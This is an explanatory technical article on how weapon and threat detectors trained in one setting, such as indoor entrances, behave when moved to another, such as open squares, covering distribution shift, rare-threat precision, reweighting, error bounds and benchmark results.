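# Moving a trained threat detector to a new setting, and checking it again

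## What a threat detector is, what changes between settings, and what a test covers

A threat detector is a trained model that scores an input, usually an image or a video frame, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Security staff use these detectors to look for guns and knives in camera footage and for prohibited items in baggage X-rays. To train a detector to find guns, engineers collect thousands of images, mark the guns in them, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its output matches the marks. The images come from particular places, cameras, people and objects, which together make up a setting. A detector trained on footage of indoor entrances (its old setting) often performs differently when its owner points it at an open square (the new setting). The owner needs to know how much performance has changed, whether retraining can repair the loss,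 and which earlier test results, proofs and approvals still count.

### From image to alarm

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors that move between settings, represents a detector's output as a set of triples, f(x) = {(bᵢ, cᵢ, sᵢ)}. For each object it finds in an image x, the detector gives a box b around the object, a class c such as "handgun", and a confidence score s. Inside the model, early layers turn pixels into features such as edges and shapes, a middle stage picks out candidate regions, and the last layers classify each candidate and tighten its box. If no candidate region covers the gun, improving the last layers will not make the model detect it. This is also true of designs that handle the candidates implicitly.

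The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) is a recent example of what surrounds this core. Dumitru and Spînu merged two public collections into 14,336 images and trained YOLOv8, a common fast detector design, to find a single class, "weapon", covering firearms, blades and blunt objects. They kept pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and bank cards in the training set without boxes, so that training penalised the model for marking a weapon in them. In operation, the system discards every box that scores below 0.7 and alerts an operator only if a detection persists over several frames.

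Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm) and the detection rate (the share of real threats that raise one). Dumitru and Spînu's clearest figures on this trade-off are for a fire and smoke detector in the same system. On 4,306 still images, the network alone raised an alarm on 89.7% of those with fire or smoke and 19.4% of those without. Stricter filters cut false alarms to 8.9% but also reduced detection to 53.6%. The score threshold was only one of the filters, and a colour check accounted for more than half of the real fires they rejected.

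Requiring a detection to persist worked much better than requiring a higher score, because it adds information. On 49 video clips, the full system with this rule gave false alarms on 1 of 25 harmless clips, compared with 13 for the network alone, and still caught 23 of 24 fires. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the true false alarm rate runs from 0.1% to 20%.

A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 864,000 frames a day, so a rate of 1% per frame would mean 8,640 false alarms a day, while 1% per passer-by might mean a few dozen.

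### Scoring the boxes

Testers need a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. They usually measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by half its width, they share half a box and cover one and a half, so their IoU is 1/3. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the tester records a missed object and a false detection, even though the detector found roughly the right spot.

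Once each box counts as right or wrong, two ratios follow. Precision is the share of detections that are real threats, and recall is another name for the detection rate. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025), a comparison of ten detectors on baggage scans, sets out how average precision (AP) combines them. The tester lowers the threshold from its highest value to its lowest, notes precision p at each level of recall r, and takes the area under the resulting curve:

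AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Many papers multiply the result by 100. The mean over object classes is called mAP, and a stricter version also averages over ten overlap cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. The weapon detector of Dumitru and Spînu scores 94.3 at the 0.5 cut-off and 69.6 on the stricter version, so many of its boxes are on the weapon but fit it loosely. The first figure matters more for a guard who only needs to know that there is a weapon.

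AP summarises performance across all thresholds, but an installed detector uses only one. Suppose every score falls by a fifth in a new setting. The ranking of the boxes stays the same, and so does AP, but fewer real guns now reach a threshold of 0.7. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn of a similar problem in network intrusion detection, where a threshold that gives a good balance on test data may give a different one on live traffic. Deshmukh and colleagues write that a gain in one stage of a detector can hide a failure in another, since mAP measures only the combined result.

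### From an indoor entrance to an open area

At an indoor entrance, people pass a few metres from a fixed camera, often one at a time, under steady lamps. In an open square they cross at any distance and in any direction, in groups, in rain or low sun. Distribution shift is the general term for any difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data met in use. It comes in three main kinds, which call for different remedies. Write x for the input, y for the correct answer (threat or no threat), p for probabilities in the old setting and q for those in the new one. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the definitions side by side:

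- Covariate shift: the inputs change, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the correct answer for a given input does not, q(y|x) = p(y|x).
- Prevalence shift: the share of threats changes, q(y) ≠ p(y), but threats and harmless cases each look as they did before, q(x|y) = p(x|y).
- Concept shift: the correct answer for the same input changes, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x).

The second kind has several names. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats "prior probability shift", "label shift" and "prevalence shift" as interchangeable.

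| What changes | Indoor entrance | Open area | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and object size | A few metres; larger objects in the image | Tens of metres; objects a few pixels wide | Covariate |
| Light and weather | Steady lamps | Sun, shadow, night, rain, fog | Covariate |
| Viewing angle | Near head height, people facing the camera | From a mast or roof, people facing any way | Covariate |
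| Crowding | One person or a few | Groups that hide one another's hands | Covariate |
| Harmless carried objects | Phones, bags, laptops | Also umbrellas, tripods, tools, sports gear | Covariate |
| Sensor noise | Low, in good light | Higher at dusk, with motion blur and dirty lenses | Covariate |
| How rare threats are | Depends on the building | Usually a different rate | Prevalence |
| What counts as a threat | The building's rules | The rules for a public place | Concept |

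Among the covariate rows, object size deserves the most attention, because doubling the distance to an object halves its width in the image and leaves a quarter of its pixels. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured handguns in three collections of surveillance images. The average size was 47 pixels in staged attacks filmed by three high-resolution cameras, 25 in staged crimes filmed both indoors and outdoors, and 16 in low-resolution footage of real robberies and shootings. Camera resolution explains part of that spread, so the figures do not isolate the effect of moving outdoors, but they do show how small a gun may be in the image. At the 0.5 cut-off, a predicted box of the right size can be off sideways by at most a third of its width, which is about 16 pixels at the largest average size and 5 at the smallest. The images also contained motion blur, phones that looked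 like guns, and guns half hidden by hands.

Public training images often come from the easy end of this range. According to *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020), most public handgun collections show the weapon in profile, filling the picture, against an even background. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a set of surveillance benchmarks, is at the hard end. Its ten scenes were filmed from considerable height and distance and are full of tiny, partly hidden objects. Different equipment can also produce different images of the same scene. One of the X-ray collections in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* comes from three scanners whose images differ in colour, depth and texture because of the scanners' specifications and wear.

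Covariate shift can harm a weapon detector even though a change such as rain doesn't affect whether an object is a gun. Training rewards anything that separates threats from harmless cases in the old data, including accidents of how people collected it. Arp and colleagues showed this with detectors of malicious Android apps. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, one detector found 96.4% of the malicious apps. When both kinds came from Google's store, the same method found 84.6%. The first detector had used the web address of Google's store as one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app. A weapon detector could learn a similar shortcut if every armed person in its training footage walked down the same corridor.

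Concept shift can happen without any change in the images. One of the collections in *CCTV-Gun* came with labels for knives and shotguns, but Yellapragada and colleagues treated both as background because they were studying handguns. A detector trained on those labels has learned not to flag shotguns. X-ray baggage collections also differ in what they count as prohibited. One includes laptops, water and cosmetics, while another lists only knives, scissors and other blades. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a new set of videos of iron, wooden and plastic rods, filmed because existing collections contained few Indian public scenes and concentrated on guns and knives. The appearance of rods in a new setting is a covariate shift if the old rules already counted them as weapons but the training images lacked them, and a concept shift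 if the old rules ignored them, in which case the old labels are now wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, since nothing in the old data can reveal an arbitrary change in the right answer.

The kinds of shift in the table overlap. A dark blur ten pixels wide in someone's hand could be a phone or a gun. If guns are a hundred times rarer in the square than at the entrance, the same blur is far more likely to be a phone in the square, even though the definition of a gun hasn't changed. Prevalence shift therefore also changes q(y|x) wherever the input is ambiguous, and greater distance makes more inputs ambiguous. A real move from an entrance to a square mixes at least two kinds of shift, and often all three.

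### Why rarity matters so much

Prevalence shift can ruin the usefulness of a detector whose detection and false-alarm rates have not moved at all. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of people who carry a weapon. Then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose d stays at 0.90 and f at 0.01, and 100,000 people pass the camera. If 1 in 1,000 carries a weapon, the detector raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 armed people and 999 of the 99,900 unarmed people. Precision is 90/1,089, or about 8.3%, so about one alarm in 12 is for a real weapon. If 1 in 100,000 carries a weapon, the same number of people produces on average 0.9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Precision falls to about 0.09%, or one real weapon in roughly 1,100 alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine at that prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 111,000.

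The rarer case is realistic. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2025) reported that its officers stopped 6,678 firearms among more than 904 million people at US airport checkpoints in 2024. That is 7.4 per million, or one firearm per 135,383 travellers, and at this prevalence the example detector would have a precision of about 0.07%. The count excludes firearms that officers missed, so the true prevalence is somewhat higher. Prevalence also varies between similar-looking sites. A separate TSA (2025) release put the rate at Minneapolis–Saint Paul airport at 3.6 per million, about half the national figure.

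Threats are far more common in test collections than in real settings. Dumitru and Spînu measured a precision of 94.3% on 2,191 images, about four in five of which contained a weapon. Even SIXray, a large collection of subway-station X-rays meant to reflect the rarity of real threats, still has a prohibited item in 8,929 of its 1,059,231 images, or 0.84%. Precision depends on the mix of cases in the test, and so does AP, which is calculated partly from precision. Under pure prevalence shift, the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, so anyone who knows the new prevalence can reweight the old results. Arp and colleagues use the term base-rate fallacy for ignoring the effect of prevalence on precision. In a survey of 49 researchers who had written security papers, 77% agreed that this fallacy occurs frequently in their field.

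### What a test result is about

Generalisation means that a detector works in a new setting without any change. Adaptation means that someone changes the detector so that it works there, for instance by fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new examples. Yellapragada and colleagues built their benchmark to examine both. They trained detectors on two of their three collections and tested them, unchanged, on the third. Then they fine-tuned the same detectors on part of the third collection and tested them on the rest. Fine-tuning produces a new model, so the second test does not directly measure how well the original model works in the new setting.

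A test result therefore applies to a version of the model, a setting and a requirement taken together. The weapon detector's 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall are for the trained network alone, without the 0.7 filter and the multi-frame rule that the installed system adds, so they are not the alarm rates an operator would see. The setting was a test portion of the same two public collections that supplied the training images. The validation and test scores both come from those collections, so a buyer cannot tell from their close match how the detector will do in a square that neither collection shows, though Dumitru and Spînu take the match as confirmation of good generalisation. The requirement was to put a box around any firearm, blade or blunt weapon with an overlap of at least 0.5.

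Moving the detector changes the setting. Retraining it changes the version, and so does altering its threshold, because the same network raises different alarms at 0.5 and 0.7. A new definition of a threat changes the requirement. After any of these changes, the old result still holds for the old combination of setting, version and requirement, but someone has to argue that it applies to the new combination or test again. *Evaluation Cards (2026)*, which reviewed 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, likewise describes evaluation results as provisional and dependent on context. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function within a declared operational domain, and for control over which configuration is in use. It warns that AI systems may be sensitive both to changes in operating context and to model updates.

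Verification means showing that a specific version of a detector meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. Testers most often do this statistically, by running the detector on a sample of cases and estimating its error rates, with a margin of error that holds only for cases drawn in the same way. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, such as every image that differs from a given one only by a small change in brightness, but it applies only to the exact weights used in the proof. Official approval is an authority's decision that the evidence is sufficient for a particular use, and its terms determine which later changes require a new decision.

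## What theory can and cannot guarantee in a new setting

Retesting a detector after a move requires labelled footage from the new site, which is slow to collect and may contain almost no real weapons. The owner usually has the labelled cases from the old test and as much unlabelled footage of the new site as the camera can record. How much the owner can conclude from these depends on which kind of shift has occurred, and the owner cannot determine that from the unlabelled footage alone.

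### Reweighting the old test

Let e(x) be the probability that the detector is wrong on input x. Under covariate shift the correct answer for a given input stays the same, so e(x) is the same in both settings, and only the mix of inputs moves from p(x) to q(x). Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

new error = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the old cases, each weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). This is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to Shimodaira (2000).

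Suppose 90% of the old test frames were bright and 10% dim, while the new site will produce 30% bright and 70% dim. The detector errs on 2% of bright frames and 20% of dim ones, so its error on the old test was 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. To match the new site, each bright frame in the old test gets a weight of 0.30/0.90 = 1/3 and each dim frame a weight of 0.70/0.10 = 7. The weighted average error is then 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. The error nearly quadruples because far more of the frames are dim, even though the error rate in each kind of light stays the same.

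Most of that estimate rests on a few frames. If the old test had 1,000 frames, only 100 were dim, and those 100 now carry 70% of the weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the 1,000 old frames count as about 200. The 95% margin around the 14.6% is roughly ±5.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.2 for 1,000 fresh frames from the new site. The reduction in sample size depends on the average squared weight, which is 5 here and so cuts the sample to a fifth. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves this link in general. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and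 Feature Views* (2017) adds that the known error bounds for reweighted training require this average to be finite, and that in practice it often isn't.

The weights grow quickly as the overlap shrinks. With a single dim frame among the 1,000, that frame would have a weight of 700, and the whole test would be about as informative as two frames. With no dim frames, the weight would be 0.70/0, which is undefined. The old data would then contain no information about dim frames. The detector might be right on all of them or wrong on all of them, so the owner could conclude only that the new error lies between 0.6% and 70.6%.

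A video frame contains millions of numbers rather than a single brightness value, and nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for whole frames. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input probability c of being new, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c), up to a constant that cancels out. The weight is infinite when c reaches 1. This happened in about 2% of cases with one of their classifiers, on data with only five variables, so they capped c at 0.99. A classifier would easily tell an indoor entrance from an open square, so hardly any of the old frames would get a useful weight. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation* points out that much of the theory also assumes that the ratio is bounded or exactly known, and tries to relax this assumption.

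Weighting is easier if one measurable condition accounts for the whole change. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if the distribution of some variable z has changed, but inputs at any given z look as they did before, then the ratio for z alone is the right weight. If z is the light level, light-meter readings are enough to estimate that ratio. The assumption fails if dim frames from the square show smaller and more distant people than dim frames from the entrance.

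### Prediction sets

Importance weights can also correct conformal prediction, which turns a model's output for a single case into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. For a threat detector the set might be "threat", "harmless" or both, and a guard would check the frames that got both. A tester takes labelled cases that the model did not train on and scores how badly the model's output fits the true answer in each. The set for a new case then includes every answer whose misfit score is no higher than roughly the 90th percentile of those scores. The 90% holds for any model, however bad, as long as the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Moving the detector to another setting breaks this condition.

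Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting each misfit score by its importance weight before taking the percentile. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, over 5,000 random splits, with intervals meant to cover the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases but only 82.2% after the researchers deliberately shifted the inputs. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test was easy, because the researchers created the shift with a simple formula that one of their two weight estimators could represent exactly. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) states that the method requires the covariate shift assumption to hold and the weights to be known or well approximated.

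Poor overlap makes these sets useless, although their guarantee still holds. The method treats the new frame as a case with the worst possible misfit score. In the example with one dim frame in 1,000, a new dim frame has a weight of 700 out of a total of 1,700, or 41%. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the cut-off becomes infinite, every dim frame gets both answers, and the guard has to look at all of them.

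An average over all cases can also hide a complete failure on weapons. If 1 person in 1,000 is armed, sets that omit "threat" for every armed person still contain the right answer for 99.9% of passers-by. A tester can avoid this by computing a separate cut-off for threats. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that such class-by-class cut-offs stay close to their intended coverage under pure prevalence shift. If the shift is unrestricted, any rule that covers every class without new labels has to include unnecessary answers in its sets. More unlabelled footage doesn't help, because the missing information is about labels.

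### Correcting scores when threats become rarer

Prevalence shift has its own correction. Suppose the detector's score s is a genuine probability, learned from data in which a share π of cases were threats, and the share in the new setting is π′. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, apply Bayes' theorem once for each setting. They assume that threats and harmless cases each look as they did before, so the unknown densities cancel, leaving

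s′ = (π′/π)s / [(π′/π)s + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))(1 − s)]

If half the training images showed a weapon and 1 person in 1,000 carries one in the new setting, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.019 after correction. The original score would have to be above 0.9995 for the corrected score to reach 0.7. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't make the detector better at telling guns from phones, but it does show how likely a weapon is at a given score and where to set the threshold.

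Usually nobody knows π′. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover it from the detector's own alarms. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f from the old test, the share of cases that raise an alarm in the new setting is a = π′d + (1 − π′)f, and therefore

π′ = (a − f)/(d − f)

If d = 0.90, f = 0.01 and 1.9% of passers-by trigger an alarm, about 1% are armed. The general version handles any number of classes by inverting a matrix of error rates. It works even with a biased or inaccurate detector, as long as the old data included every class and the error rates differ enough between classes for the matrix to be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever d and f are not equal.

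Saerens and colleagues had proposed another method, which starts from the old share, corrects every score with the formula above, takes the average corrected score as the new share, and repeats until the share settles. They trained a network on artificial data split evenly between two classes and tested it on data where the first class made up 10%. The repeated correction estimated that share at 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the method based on error rates, and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the repeated correction, applied to calibrated scores, was the best earlier approach. The paper's new method estimates shares more accurately on two standard collections of digits and small photographs.

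Weapons are far rarer than any class in these tests, so even a small error in the false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate of prevalence. Suppose 1 person in 100,000 is armed and the true false-alarm rate is 1.01% instead of the 1.00% measured in the old test. The formula then overestimates prevalence by about 1 in 8,900, which is more than ten times the true prevalence.

A bigger difficulty is that both methods assume each class looks the same in the new setting, even if it becomes more or less common. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which makes the disease more common without changing how it looks on a chest X-ray. Moving a camera from an entrance to a square does change how a gun looks, and it also brings umbrellas and tripods into view. If those objects push the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the formula gives an estimate that more than 2% of the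 public are armed, because it attributes the extra alarms to weapons.

### Estimating error without labels

The owner therefore has one correction for covariate shift and another for prevalence shift, and needs to know which to use. Unlabelled footage may be consistent with either shift. In a hypothetical old test, half the people were armed. The detector raises an alarm whenever it finds a dark, elongated shape in a hand, which happens for 90% of armed people and 30% of unarmed people. Its overall error is 20%, and it raises an alarm for 60% of people. In the new setting, it does so for only 36%.

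Under covariate shift, 75% of people with a visible shape are still armed, as are 12.5% of those without one. The new error is then 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%. Under prevalence shift, the drop to 36% in the share of people with a visible shape means that 10% of people are now armed, and the new error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. The same footage is therefore consistent with either a fall or a rise in error.

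Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if some assumption about the shift determines their correct answers. So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

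Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method, average thresholded confidence. Using labelled old data, the tester sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the detector's error rate. If the old error rate was 3.8%, then 3.8% of the old cases fall below the threshold. If 15% of unlabelled new cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated new error rate is 15%. Across a range of image and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method's unstated assumption is that confidence drops along with accuracy. A detector that confidently mistakes a folded umbrella for a rifle violates this assumption, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail on some shifts.

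Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a threat detector. If 1 person in 1,000 is armed, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy is almost useless for judging how many weapons a detector misses.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests an estimator that uses the class shares of the training data as its reference. Most of its estimates of the error rate are within 0.1 of the true rate, which is accurate enough to show that a detector has broken down, but not to tell a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that label-free methods commonly assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. It examines the case where the population changes and the data is also faulty, as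 would happen if a new crowd were filmed through a dirty lens.

### An upper limit on the new error

All of these estimates depend on knowing the kind of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask for less and get a ceiling instead of an estimate. Let H be the set of all detectors that the training method could have produced. For every detector in H,

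new error ≤ old error + ½ · divergence + λ

The divergence measures how much the rate of disagreement between two detectors in H can change between the old setting and the new one. For each pair, the gap is the difference between how often they disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones, and the divergence is twice the largest gap. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of old and new errors that any single detector in H can achieve.

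To prove the bound, let h* be the detector with the lowest joint error. Any other detector's error on new inputs is at most the error of h* on new inputs plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old inputs by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on old inputs is at most the sum of their errors on old inputs. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.

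A tester can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to separate old frames from new ones and computing 2 × (1 − the sum of its error rates on the two groups). The classifier has to be one that marks where two detectors in H disagree. If it errs on 40% of each group, the divergence is 0.4, and the detector from the brightness example, with its old error of 3.8%, has a ceiling of 23.8% plus λ. If it errs on only 5% of each, the ceiling is 93.8% plus λ, which is too high to be useful, and frames from a square and an entrance are likely to be at least that easy to separate. Finding the best separating classifier is also computationally intractable, so testers use an approximate one. A weaker classifier underestimates the divergence, which makes the ceiling too low.

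Nobody can compute λ from old labels and unlabelled new inputs, because one of the two error rates it adds together is the error in the new setting. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), which sharpens the classical bound, makes the same point about the problem it studies. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small, which is often reasonable. People can recognise a gun both indoors and outdoors, so a flexible enough model presumably could too. But if the rules ban metal rods in the square and allow them at the entrance, every detector gets rods wrong in one place or the other, and λ is large whenever rods are common.

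In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) object that bounds of this type are overly pessimistic because they describe the worst detector in H. They work with averages instead. They start from a probability distribution over possible pairs of settings and correct labellings, keep the labellings that fit the old labels, and measure how uncertain the answers for new inputs remain. They prove that this uncertainty sets a lower bound on the error of any learning method. Someone still has to supply the starting distribution, which now contains the assumption about how the settings are related.

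### What no method can do without new labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better method could do without some of these assumptions. It considers three: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for learning to succeed, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. For each of those two insufficient pairs, the paper gives settings in which every method without new labels can be wrong at least half the time, with a probability of at least one half.

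The construction for a small divergence places the inputs at evenly spaced points along a line. The old setting uses only the odd-numbered points, which are all harmless, and the new setting uses only the even-numbered ones. The points are so close together that simple threshold rules can hardly tell the two settings apart. The even-numbered points might all be harmless or all be threats, and a learning method gets the same data in both cases. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them.

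The covariate shift assumption holds in this example because no input occurs in both settings, so no input's correct answer can differ between them. Camera footage is similar, because two frames are almost never identical pixel for pixel. The assumption helps only if we also assume that inputs that look alike have the same correct answer.

Reweighting the training data can backfire in the same way. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with those from 0.7 to 0.9 harmless and all the others threats. The model must use a single cut-off, calling everything below it a threat and everything above it harmless. Its best choice is 0.7, which misclassifies only the inputs above 0.9. If the new setting contains only inputs above 0.9, the model calls them all harmless without reweighting and all threats with it. Reweighting therefore cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the old labels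 still apply, but raises it from 0% to 100% if the labels in that range have flipped, and the unlabelled data are the same in both cases.

The theorems cover worst cases, and real scenes are not laid out to defeat a detector. A detector moved to a new setting may still work well, although the theorems rule out a guarantee that it will.

In testable learning with distribution shift, a recent area of theory, the learning method either rejects the new inputs or returns a classifier with a proof that its error on them is close to the best achievable. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind that assume nothing about the new inputs. One of them learns networks with a single hidden layer from well-behaved training data, but modern detectors have dozens of layers. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution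 Shift* (2026) relates all-or-nothing rejection of the new inputs to an alternative in which the classifier abstains on individual inputs. That alternative would suit a guarded entrance better, because a person can check the frames the model leaves unclassified.

A small number of new labels does not remove the problem either, at least in theory. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that when an adversary chooses the settings, labelled examples from the new setting do not reduce the amount of old data needed until there are enough of them to learn from them alone. That takes on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where v measures the flexibility of the class of models, ε is the tolerated excess error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Testing a finished detector takes far fewer examples because the number needed does not depend on v. About 400 randomly chosen labelled cases are enough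 to estimate its error rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating its detection rate as precisely takes about 400 armed people, which is much harder to arrange.

### Making the two settings look alike

The divergence in the Ben-David bound vanishes if the model's internal features make old and new inputs indistinguishable, and many adaptation methods train the features to do this. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how this can fail. In their example, old inputs lie between −1 and 0, with threats above −½, and new inputs lie between 1 and 2, with threats below 1½. The rule "threat if between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both settings. Sliding the old inputs up by 1 and the new ones down by 1 makes both groups fill the interval from 0 to 1 and match exactly, but the old threats are now in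 the upper half and the new threats in the lower half. Any rule is then wrong at each point in exactly one of the settings, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. The divergence is zero, but λ has risen from 0 to 1, and nobody can detect that rise without labels from the new setting. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that alignment can introduce an error that the available data do not show.

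When prevalence differs between the two settings, perfect alignment makes some error unavoidable, because the detector then raises alarms at the same rate in both. If half of the old images show a weapon and almost none of the new ones do, the error rates in the two settings must add up to nearly 50% or more. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers partial alignment, though it is looser in this simple case. They also used a standard alignment method to train digit classifiers on collections that contained the digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten rounds of training and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the old one kept improving, so testing only on the old collection would not have revealed the decline.

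### From whole images to boxes

All of this theory concerns models that give one answer per input, but a weapon detector returns a set of boxes. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that the bounds do not transfer directly because the output has no fixed number of answers to mark right or wrong, and a tester must first match predicted boxes to true ones. A limit on the average error per frame also puts no direct limit on average precision (AP). AP is not an average of errors over frames, and one confident false detection can lower precision at every level of recall.

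The remaining obstacle is inside the detector. Deshmukh and colleagues write its output as

P(y|x) = ∫ P(y|b, x) P(b|x) db

where b stands for the candidate regions that the middle stage proposes in image x, and y for the final boxes and classes. The last layers control only P(y|b, x), and their input comes from another part of the same model. The Ben-David bound takes the distribution of inputs as given. Here, retraining the early layers changes the inputs that reach the last ones.

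This also limits how much a partial repair can help. Suppose the candidates cover 95% of guns at the entrance but only 60% in the square, where guns are smaller, and the last layers recognise 95% of the guns that reach them. The detection rate falls from 90% to 57%. Perfect last layers would raise it only to 60%, because the other 40% of guns never reach them.

The theory still applies to the detector as a whole. With a fixed threshold, the detector labels each frame as alarm or no alarm, so it is an ordinary two-way classifier, and importance weighting and the Ben-David bound both apply. They put a limit on the rate of wrong alarms and missed frames but don't show which stage is at fault. To find that stage, Deshmukh and colleagues recommend separately measuring, in the new setting, the share of true objects that the candidates cover and the accuracy of the last layers when a tester gives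 them the correct boxes. Both measurements need people to draw boxes on footage from the new site.

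## Tests of unchanged detectors in settings they were not trained for

Theory can't guarantee how well a detector will work in a new setting, so the surest way to find out is to run it there, unchanged, on labelled footage. Weapon detection researchers have done little of this. *AI-Based Weapon Detection for Security Surveillance* (2025), a review of 101 papers published between 2016 and 2025, reports ranges of 78% to 99.5% for precision, 83% to 97% for recall and about 70 to 99 for mAP, and lists limited real-world validation as a persistent problem in the field. The choice of images is part of the reason. Yellapragada and colleagues point out that most of the 51,000 annotated images in one earlier collection came from a database of guns in films, television and video games.

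### Handguns in three collections of camera footage

The CCTV-Gun benchmark directly measures how well handgun detectors work on footage from unfamiliar cameras, although it dates from 2023 and its five detectors are older designs. Three of them (Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR and DetectoRS) share a standard feature extractor called ResNet-50. The other two are versions of Faster R-CNN with newer extractors, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. All five started from weights trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Yellapragada and colleagues trained each detector on two of three image collections and tested it on the third. To show how much performance drops on the unfamiliar collection, they also trained each detector on a single collection and tested it on held-out images from that same collection.

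| | Real crimes (UCF) | Staged crimes (Monash) | Mock attack (USRT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,616 | 2,857 | 3,294 |
| Different backgrounds | 76 | 41 | 3 |
| Image size in pixels | 320 × 240 | 512 × 512 | 1920 × 1080 |
| Images with a handgun | 99% | Over 99% | 34% |
| Handgun AP, trained on the same collection | 43.4–57.4 (mean 52.1) | 86.8–91.7 (mean 88.7) | 36.5–48.9 (mean 44.4) |
| Handgun AP, trained on the other two | 3.7–11.7 (mean 8.0) | 47.8–61.2 (mean 53.2) | 15.9–27.3 (mean 23.4) |

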